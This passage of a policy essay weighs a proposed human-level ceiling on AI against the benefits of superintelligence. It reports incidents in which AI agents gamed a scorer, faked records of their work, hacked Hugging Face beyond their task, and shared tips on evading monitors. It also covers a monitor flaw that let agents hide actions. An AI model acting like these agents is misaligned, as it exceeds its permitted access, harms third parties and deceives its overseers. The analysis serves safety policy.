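Theoretical work suits a long stop because researchers can do it without a more capable model to study. AI labour can also speed it up, since software can check proofs. Irving expects some of the methods that work to be slower and more expensive than those that don't. A company in a race might reject a training method that took two to ten times as long, but it could have time to use one during a stop.

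The main objection, which echoes Belrose's complaint about early alignment theory, is that a proof applies to a real system only if the system meets the proof's assumptions. Proofs that a method fails may be more useful at first than proofs that one works. Developers have good reason to abandon a method that fails even under generous assumptions, but when a method is proven to work, they must still judge whether a superhuman system would meet the assumptions.

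## Dangers that remain under the ceiling

Research on how to align superhuman systems could take years, and millions of human-level systems might be working in the meantime. A ceiling does not stop those systems from doing harm, or people from doing harm with them. Whether a longer pause helps depends on how the risk changes from year to year. A steady 5% yearly chance of catastrophe adds up to about 40% over ten years, but if people halve the risk every year, the total stays just under 10%, with most of it in the first two years.

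### Agents that break the rules together

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the best-documented case of AI agents doing serious harm that nobody asked for. OpenAI's technical report traces it to a July 2026 test of hacking ability, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to find out how much the models could do. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. There are 198 that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

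OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but on 8 July they began leaving messages in an internal service they all used. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Most ran an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Within hours they had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they got the answers, so hundreds looked for ways to fool it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked, although their recorded reasoning shows that they knew this was outside their task.

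One agent handed out work to hundreds of others. Agents signed their messages to prevent impersonation, and some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the group. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several results that no agent of similar ability could have reached alone. The group also made mistakes. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody answered.

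OpenAI missed earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to the same test but let the run continue. In early July, agents overloaded the shared service until it failed. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face four days later. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after Hugging Face had publicly reported a break-in.

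The attack strengthens the case for limiting how many copies of a model a developer may run, as well as how capable the model is. Much of the agents' success seems to have come from their numbers, speed and persistence, none of which requires superhuman intelligence.

The incident is much weaker evidence that the agents wanted lasting power, because they were trying to pass a test. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done, but the fakes the investigators found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people. Wijk and colleagues mostly studied the week of 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine how agents later broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and could not rule out that it misled them about what copies of itself had done.

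Other cases soon followed or came to light. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways earlier tests had not caught. Fortune (2026) reported that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki, where they swapped tips on cheating and hiding from human monitors. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, though the company still considered Hugging Face the worst case.

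Other companies' models have done similar things. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* lists four incidents in which Anthropic had mistakenly left models connected to the internet during security tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 confused a real business with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 attempts by models to manipulate people to get results, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that in October about 40 agents probed Epoch AI's website after a research company told them never to give up on an impossible task. The research company identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

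Nobody knows how common such incidents are. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 a day in the month to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak in March. The security company Manifold counted only 59 publicly reported cases from July 2025 to September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The two groups evidently count different things, and more people have been looking since July. Companies took a median of 70 days to disclose the cases Manifold counted, and only 12% of the disclosures named the exact model and version. Inspectors enforcing a ceiling would need faster and more detailed reports.

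A longer stop should make this kind of failure rarer. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded its models for cheating and for probing their surroundings, which developers can try to correct. By OpenAI's own estimates, the instructions and software it uses in its products could make models over 100 times less likely to break into other systems during the test, and the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But fixing visible misbehaviour would do little about a model that waits for a better opportunity. Owners will also probably run more agents each year, so the risk will fall only if oversight improves faster than the number of agents grows.

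### People who misuse the permitted systems

A model with no aims of its own can still help a criminal. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. OpenAI now expects attackers to build groups of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face and to use them deliberately. In August, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that within months AI could help people attack hospitals and water treatment plants, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*. The letter is a forecast, and some signatories sell the defences it calls for.

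Defenders gain an advantage over time because they can use the permitted models to find and repair flaws, and attackers do not get a stronger model the following year while the ceiling holds. The danger lasts longest for organisations that are slow to update their software, such as small hospitals and utilities.

The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks related to work with viruses. Of those who could use AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant, but only about four people in the first group and five in the second completed the tasks, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on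 completion. A further analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit.

Models already know a lot about virology. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), OpenAI's o3 answered 44% of questions about practical laboratory problems correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. The trial suggests that beginners struggled to turn such knowledge into laboratory work, but a human-level ceiling would allow models that teach better than the ones they used. Trained people may also benefit more than beginners. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, although it judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel biological or chemical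 weapons.

A longer stop gives more people time to try to engineer a disease, so time alone does not reduce this risk. Governments would have to use the years to screen orders for synthetic DNA, detect outbreaks earlier and stockpile protective equipment. If they did, the world could be safer from engineered diseases at the end of the stop than at the start.

### Stolen and published models

The safeguards described so far depend on someone controlling the computers that run the model. A thief who copies the weights can train away the model's refusals and run it without monitoring wherever there are enough chips. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can do the same.

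The size of the model's file offers some protection against theft. At 100 megabits a second, a thief would need 22 hours to copy the 1,000 gigabytes of a trillion-parameter model. If the building's hardware limited all outgoing traffic to one megabit a second, copying would take about three months. A research site could work under that limit because text takes up little space. But a site that ran 100,000 copies for customers, each producing ten words a second, would need nearly 50 megabits a second, and at that speed a thief could copy the model in about two days. It is therefore hard to keep the limit very low while selling the model widely.

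A thief could still carry the model out on a storage device. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 distinct ways to steal a model, including hacking, bribery and physical break-ins. The model itself might also help a thief, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights on parts of the company's research systems without an outside accomplice.

The danger of model theft grows with the length of the stop. A stolen model is out of date within months in a race, but under a ceiling it matches the best legal systems for as long as the stop lasts. That makes it more worth stealing, and a single theft cannot be undone. Better security can reduce the yearly chance of theft, but it has to succeed every year.

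### Coups and gradual disempowerment

Perfectly obedient systems create a different problem, because they may obey the wrong people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that anyone who seizes power today needs the help of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI that can do their jobs removes this check. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal only to him. A company's leaders could also secretly make the systems they sell to the army loyal to themselves, or keep the best hacking and planning tools for their own use.

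A ceiling helps with the last of these, because rivals can catch up while the leader waits. It does little about loyal replacements, since an AI system doesn't have to be superhuman to follow an illegal order. Confining human-level AI to a few secured data centres also means that a would-be dictator has fewer places to seize in order to control it.

Sceptics reply that a coup takes physical force, which software cannot supply without robots or willing people. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread slowly through fields where mistakes have serious consequences, which would give institutions decades to adapt. If they are right, the danger is small in the first years of a stop but could grow as armies and ministries automate. Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards that governments could adopt before that happens, such as auditing AI systems for hidden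 loyalties, training them to refuse to help with a coup, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful ones.

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI does the work, a government can get its revenue from AI companies and has less reason to listen to citizens. Firms and states that hand decisions to AI may gain an advantage over those that do not, so the change can continue even if most people dislike it. Companies that grow rich from it can then influence the laws meant to protect people.

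The main objection is that people would still have votes and property. Pensioners, for example, keep a lot of political influence after they stop working. Aligned AI advisers could also warn people that they were losing control and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because those who hold back lose out to competitors. The history of oil states gives this view some support, since many governments that live on oil revenue are not very accountable to their citizens. Norway, which had strong institutions before it found oil, is a prominent exception.

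This process requires only human-level AI, so a ceiling does not prevent it, and each further year gives it more time to work. Racing on to superintelligence could replace people even faster. A ceiling gives voters more time to respond than a race would, but it exposes them to a danger that an immediate halt could have avoided.

### Jobs

The same replacement of workers would take away people's incomes before it took away their political influence. So far the measured effects are concentrated among the young. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. Other factors, such as a slump in hiring by technology companies, could also cause such a gap. Even if AI caused all of it, the AI systems involved still need a lot of supervision.

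A human-level ceiling would permit AI systems that cost much less than human workers, and the basic rule doesn't limit how many an employer may use. Job losses would probably rise during a long stop as companies reorganised around AI. A fixed ceiling would at least make planning easier, because students could choose a course with a better idea of what AI would be able to do by the time they graduated. Governments could also tax AI labour or give citizens a share of its profits. If they did neither, workers who had lost their jobs might come to resent being told that the ceiling keeps them safe.

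### Whether the systems have interests

The dangers described so far are to humans, but AI systems may also be at risk. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo et al., 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have goals of their own that matter morally. It does not claim that any current system is conscious or has such goals. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive, in which case no amount of computation on ordinary chips would produce it.

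Even a small chance that AI copies matter morally is important when there are many of them. Suppose a project runs ten million copies for five years, and there is a 1% chance that each copy matters as much as one person. The expected total is equivalent to 500,000 years of human life. This calculation treats each copy as a separate individual, which may be wrong, and leaves out whether their lives would be good or bad.

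Many of the measures that make the systems safer would be hard to justify if the systems had interests. Researchers would confine them, read their reasoning, deceive them in tests and train some to have bad aims. A longer stop means more of this treatment, but also more time to find out whether it harms them. Developers could meanwhile take precautions that take few resources, such as storing old models instead of deleting them and letting a model decline distressing tasks that have no research value. But granting the systems freedom before anyone could trust them would defeat the purpose of the stop.

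### The powers of the enforcer

Whoever enforces the ceiling would know where the world's AI chips are and could order their owners to switch them off. Enforcement requires these powers, but a corrupt enforcer could approve its allies' research, shut down its opponents' data centres on a pretext, or keep the best systems for itself. If the United States and China controlled the enforcer together, they could use it to hold back every other country. Its officials would also have a reason to keep finding dangers, because they would lose their authority when the ceiling was lifted.

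The enforcer would probably need AI as well. Investigators of the July attack needed AI to read about 1,300 long transcripts, and inspectors would have far more to read. Someone who built a hidden loyalty into the inspectors' AI could conceal violations or invent them.

The body that enforces a treaty could come to monitor everyone else's AI while nobody monitored its own. This is a greater danger than the loss of privacy, which is people's main worry about treaty surveillance. Governments could forbid the enforcer to run frontier research, require several countries to approve any shutdown, let owners appeal to an independent court, and have rival countries supply and audit the AI that inspectors use. These checks would slow the response to a real violation, so the enforcer might need the power to order a short emergency shutdown that lapses unless a court confirms it. The checks matter more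 the longer the ceiling stays in place, because emergency powers tend to become ordinary ones and fewer officials would remember working without them.

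## Benefits given up by waiting

Holding AI at roughly human level would delay any benefits an aligned superintelligence could bring, and some people alive today would die before those benefits arrived. Others would lose much less, because human-level systems could provide much of what they want from AI.

### What needs superhuman ability

In the interview Reed wrote up, Geoffrey Irving expects aligned superintelligence to end ageing, write software almost free of bugs, and make it possible to colonise space and copy human minds into computers, perhaps within years. He reasons that scientists rely heavily on educated guesses, and that superintelligent systems would guess far better and could test their guesses with automated experiments and accurate simulations.

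Some benefits depend more on the number of AI workers than on superhuman ability. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, suggests that "a hundred million virtual Einsteins, Von Neumanns, and Doudnas" might bring cures for cancer and nearly free clean energy. Plan A would permit such workers because it stops at about the level of the top human geniuses. A limit at the level of a competent professional would rule them out, so society would give up more benefits by waiting. Under either limit, chips being used for alignment research can't be used for medical research at the same time.

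The largest loss is probably in medicine. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then reach patients worldwide. Trials would also delay treatments developed by superintelligence, at least at first. But superintelligence might choose better treatments to test and might reverse ageing, which causes most of the deaths that medicine can now only postpone.

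### The product overhang

Irving is not very worried that a stop would end economic growth. He sees a "product overhang", meaning that people have learned to use only a small part of what existing models can do. He thinks that if companies stopped training new models for ten years, people would still be finding better uses for the old ones. When Reed asked why this potential had not shown up in growth statistics, Irving pointed to the wide use of coding models and to his own experience of getting better at using them.

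That is mostly anecdote, but some test results support him. GPT-6 Astra did much better on the ARC Prize games when run in different software, so a finished model can have a lot of unused ability. There is a similar gap in science. Jones notes that OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% on an exam of doctoral-level science questions, while doctoral students in the relevant fields scored about 70%. Yet in the randomised trial described earlier, AI models from mid-2025 gave beginners no clear advantage in the laboratory.

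An overhang would explain this gap, since people may need years to learn how to turn a model's knowledge into results. But the models may be less useful than their exam scores suggest. The agents Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering for a research project but were poor at judging what was worth doing, and better software may not fix that. So the product overhang is probably large for coding and office work, but much less certain for scientific discovery.

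Even if the overhang is large, a stop deprives people of the difference between what they gain from old models and what they would have gained from new ones. Stronger models might also be easier to adopt, if they needed less supervision and less special software. Irving acknowledges the trade-off and would still rather have the time. His argument is a good response to the fear of economic stagnation, but it is little help to someone with an incurable disease.

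### The break-even for people now alive

Bostrom puts the number of deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Rounded down to 60 million, that is 0.73% of the world's 8.2 billion people. If superintelligence would prevent every death, a year's delay means that 0.73% of people die who would otherwise have lived. The delay therefore saves lives on balance if it reduces the chance of human extinction by more than 0.73 percentage points.

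Superintelligence would probably not prevent every death. If it prevented half, the break-even would fall to 0.37 points. A slow rollout by itself doesn't lower the break-even much. Suppose new treatments take ten years to reach people. A launch in 2030 saves lives from 2040 and a launch in 2031 saves them from 2041, so the delay still leads to a year of preventable deaths. The delay causes fewer deaths only if people use it to shorten the rollout, for instance by having human-level systems help design trials and build factories.

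| Share of deaths superintelligence would prevent | Reduction in extinction risk needed, if the rollout is a full year later | If faster rollout makes up half the year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.73 points | 0.37 points |
| 50% | 0.37 points | 0.18 points |
| 10% | 0.07 points | 0.04 points |

These figures count every death equally. Most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would kill people of all ages. If superintelligence cured diseases but didn't extend the normal lifespan, the people it saved might gain 15 years each, compared with the 40 years an average person would lose to extinction. If we count years of life instead of deaths, the break-even would fall from 0.73 to about 0.27 points.

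The calculation also limits how long a delay can be worthwhile. If superintelligence would prevent every death but building it today carries a 5% risk of extinction, even a stop that removed the whole risk would be worthwhile only if it lasted less than about seven years. If the risk is 20%, the limit is about 27 years. The early years of research will probably reduce the risk most, so another year of delay could stop being worthwhile long before either limit.

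People differ widely from the average. A healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country has a 0.05 to 0.08% chance of dying in a given year, so for them a year's delay is worthwhile even if it reduces the risk from AI by only 0.1 percentage points. For someone with a 10% chance of dying this year, the delay would have to reduce that risk by 10 percentage points. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable, and that a policy giving priority to the worst off should allow less delay.

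One reply is that people who have already had a full life lose less by dying. Bostrom doubts this, because old age is now often painful and lonely, and superintelligence might restore people's health. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Concern for family may lead old people to want a delay for their grandchildren and young people to want to hurry for their parents.

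### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom compares superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people now have an average of 40 years left, and a successful launch would give them 1,400, the life expectancy of someone who always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately is better than never launching if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the risk that everyone dies, so it is better at any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

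The comparison with "never" says little about a temporary ceiling, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait if research steadily reduces the risk. By his formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate afterwards and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Faster research makes it worth holding out for a lower risk, and a higher death rate makes it worth accepting more.

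Bostrom sets m₀, the annual death rate, at 2.5%, or one divided by 40 years. This gives the right average remaining lifespan but overstates deaths in the near future, because most people alive today are far from dying. The actual rate is 0.73%, less than a third of his figure. The table shows the results of his formula at both rates, with his other assumptions unchanged.

| Risk if launched now | Yearly fall in that risk | Best wait at a 2.5% death rate | Best wait at 0.73% |
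|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | a tenth | none | none |
| 5% | half | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | a tenth | 8 months | 12 years |
| 20% | half | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | a tenth | 9.4 years | 20 years |
| 50% | half | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The longest waits in the last column are too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. But for waits of a few years, a death rate of 0.73% is more accurate than Bostrom's figure, and it supports a considerably longer stop.

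The more detailed models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are closer to the proposal for a human-level ceiling. In these, researchers make their fastest progress just after AGI arrives, when they can study the real system and use it to help them. In one version, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year and 5% for five years after that. The best pause is about four months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%.

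Most of these pauses end exactly when a phase of faster progress ends, so their lengths largely reflect a schedule that Bostrom assumed. If AI labour kept alignment research moving quickly for five years, the best pause could be several years even at moderate risk. It would also be longer if human-level systems greatly reduced deaths in the meantime. With a starting risk of 50%, cutting the death rate during the pause to the level expected after launch extends the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

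A commenter on Bostrom's paper objects that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Another says the paper ignores what people want for their children and for the world. Bostrom answers that he counted only the interests of people now alive, which he regards as just one part of a full moral view. This is a fair reply, but it means his waiting times are not a complete case for any policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

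### Jones on income and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks how large a one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, while at 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit.

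| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite income at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2 or 3, even infinite income justifies hardly more risk than 10% growth does, because people who are already well off gain little from more money but would lose everything in an extinction. A longer life, however, keeps its value as income rises, and halving the death rate in the model doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Human-level systems could supply much of the extra income, so the case for going beyond human level rests mainly on whether superintelligence would save lives that human-level AI couldn't.

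These percentages are based on a choice between using the AI and never using it. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out the option of waiting while research makes the AI safer, so even a risk below the cutoff may be worth reducing first. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the model to include pauses. A coding error affected the original results. In the August 2025 correction, a pause was the best choice in some cases.

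Jones's 2025 paper gives a way to put a price on lost growth. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of national output each year to reduce AI's existential risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. A stop that cost Americans 5% of output for ten years would cost about $42,500 each, so at that value of life it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of death by more than about 0.4 percentage points. But if superintelligence would have brought 10% annual growth, incomes after ten years would be 2.6 times today's instead of 1.2 times, and the stop would cost far more than 5% of output.

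### Why future people change the answer

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom reached almost the opposite conclusion from his 2026 paper because he counted everyone who might ever live. By his most cautious estimate, each second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses more than ten trillion possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

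Someone who gives future people full weight should therefore accept almost any delay that makes eventual success more likely. Counting only people now alive means weighing safety against speed, and Bostrom thought in 2003 that this view would favour speed more than the first view does. Most people probably hold a view in between, caring about their grandchildren's world but not about trillions of people who might live in other galaxies.

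Discounting, which gives less weight to benefits the further off they are, can favour either waiting or haste. In Bostrom's 2026 model, a 3% yearly discount makes centuries of extra life less valuable, which favours waiting longer. If life after the launch would also be much better than life now, discounting favours haste, because waiting postpones the improvement. In Jones's model with infinite income and a risk aversion of 2, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI doesn't extend lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate.

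Research on AI can't settle these disagreements about values, but it could help determine how much each year of work lowers the danger. If a year of alignment research under the ceiling cut the risk from 20% to 15%, the delay would easily be worthwhile on most of these views. If it cut the risk from 2% to 1.9%, the delay would meet the break-even for people now alive only if superintelligence would prevent fewer than about one death in seven.

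### Other catastrophes and a stop that never ends

The case against delay is strongest if the world is becoming more dangerous for other reasons. Aligned superintelligence might help prevent wars and defend against engineered diseases, so each year without it prolongs those dangers. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs this background risk against the one-time risk of launching. Carlsmith puts the background risk of permanent ruin at 0.1% a year, which would raise the break-even only from 0.73 to 0.83 points. But if criminals with human-level AI raised that risk to 2% a year, the break-even would be about 2.7 points, and a long stop would be much harder to justify. Supporters of a ceiling can reply that human-level systems would also help defenders, and that a misaligned superintelligence would be a worse danger than those it was meant to prevent.

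A temporary stop could also become permanent. Bostrom compares ending it to getting into cold water, which a swimmer may sincerely plan to do but find a reason to put off each time. The people in charge could likewise keep postponing without anyone changing their mind, if they were always healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades. A strictly enforced global ban would make this more likely, because no country could go ahead and show that the danger had passed. Bostrom thinks the risk is greater if a ban comes from a political movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful.

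In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom counts anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential as an existential disaster, even if nobody dies. On that view, a permanent ceiling on AI is almost as bad as extinction. Suppose a ceiling would reduce the risk of extinction from 10% to 4%. Going ahead now gives a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, and the ceiling improves on that only if the probability that it becomes permanent is below 6.25%. If there is a one in ten chance that governments would never lift it, the chance of avoiding disaster is about 86% (96% of 90%), so a supporter who believes this should, on this view, oppose the ceiling.

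People who care mainly about those now alive may see a permanent ceiling as much less terrible. Those now alive would lose the chance of a very long life, but they would still have ordinary lives and whatever human-level AI could provide. For people who hold this view, the example favours the ceiling unless they value the extra centuries highly.

Several things could also keep a stop from becoming permanent. Bostrom expects competition between countries or companies to prevent endless postponement in most cases, and worries mainly about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion. Patients and their families would have a strong reason to demand an end to the stop once resuming looked safe. Governments could also make the stop expire unless they voted to renew it, though an expiry date might force them to resume before researchers were ready. A stop that lasts too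 long can still be lifted, which is a good reason to err on the side of delay when the alternative risks irreversible extinction, but lifting it later wouldn't help the people who died while it was in force.

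## Deciding when to lift the ceiling

Whether a stop ends too soon or lasts too long depends on the conditions for lifting it and on who decides whether developers have met them. Governments should agree on both before the stop begins, because later each government will know which choices favor it.

### The published conditions

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence sets two conditions: "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". It gives no numerical threshold for either. A survey could measure the consensus, but the result would depend on whom it covered. If 90% of 1,000 company researchers and half of 500 academics thought it safe to resume, the combined share would be 77%, which would pass a two-thirds test that the academics alone would fail. Company researchers know the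 systems best, but many would also profit from resuming. Measuring public buy-in would also depend on whom the survey covered, since Americans and Chinese make up only about a fifth of the people who would bear the risk.

Scher and colleagues have a longer list of conditions for ending their halt, which would also suit a ceiling. Alignment researchers should have a years-long record of solving problems in their field and should agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. There should be strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI, and a globally monitored project should continue development cautiously. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or concentrated power.

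Other plans use a fixed term, such as the 20 years in *A Narrow Path*. A date is easy to check, but it doesn't depend on what researchers will have learned by then. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough. They would prepare for a long halt, which leaders could shorten if the problem turned out to be easier than expected.

A staged release ties each advance to safeguards. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form, in which a developer whose model has a certain dangerous ability must have certain protections in place or delay. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something similar for superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed people, and those limits could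 rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each threshold. The first threshold would centre on monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Altman and Brockman also leave open where the first limit should be, who would verify it and what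 would happen to a company that broke it.

| Condition | Who could check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | A survey body independent of the companies | The result depends on whom it asks |
| Public buy-in | Pollsters or electoral authorities | Nobody has said which countries count |
| Record of solved alignment problems | Outside researchers who repeat the work | A field can choose problems it expects to solve |
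| Controls on misuse and theft | Teams hired to attack them | New methods of attack |
| Monitored joint project | Inspectors | A well-watched project can still build something unsafe |
| End of a fixed term | Anyone | No link to safety |
| Safeguards at each threshold | An agency or licensed evaluator | Someone has to decide what is sufficient |

### A safety case for a system nobody has built

A developer would need a safety case, which is a structured argument that its safeguards are sufficient. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases have a history in safety-critical industries. Governments would first have to say how much risk is acceptable. Researchers at Anthropic think a safety case would ideally bound the probability of catastrophe, but that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible.

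A system that does not exist yet has no test results, so its developer has to start with a narrow claim, such as that training the next model in a sealed data centre has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The developer could argue that a catastrophe would happen only if the model had harmful aims, it broke out, and the monitors missed it. If these events have chances of 5%, 2% and 10% and are independent, the chance of all three happening is 1 in 10,000.

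The evidence would come from weaker models and from attempts to break out of the data centre. Outside challengers would then look for flaws in the argument, starting with the assumption of independence. If there is a 1% chance that the model is capable enough to defeat both the containment and the monitors, the total risk is at least 5% of 1%, or 5 in 10,000, which is five times the limit.

Once the model exists, the developer can test it and should then make a new case before staff use it and another before release, since each step gives the model more access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar sequence, with a safety review between stages. The company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls later.

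On 29 September, OpenAI published training guidelines that cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should clean their training data so that models do not gain by cheating, limit how often a model may recognise that it is in a test, attack their own test environments, and keep records that agents cannot alter. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

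The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A list of safeguards makes a safety case only if someone shows that no serious danger gets past all of them. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model abandoned it. Under the guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve a run. Ideally, he would also give the board and members of the technical staff a veto, so that the power is not held at one level of management.

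Outsiders have had a limited chance to challenge OpenAI's evidence. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, which would have undermined any safety case that relied on those monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, from which the company was allowed to remove sensitive information.

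Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined a narrower question. OpenAI had accidentally let automated graders see some models' step-by-step reasoning during training, which might have taught the models to hide it. OpenAI concluded that the mistake had not made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood mostly agreed. Reviewers deciding whether to lift the ceiling would need stronger terms than either of these reviews had, including the right to verify repairs and publish objections.

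### What clean tests can prove

Suppose a system fails at random in a share p of trials. The chance that it passes all n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. If it does pass them all, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the same bound requires about 47,000 trials.

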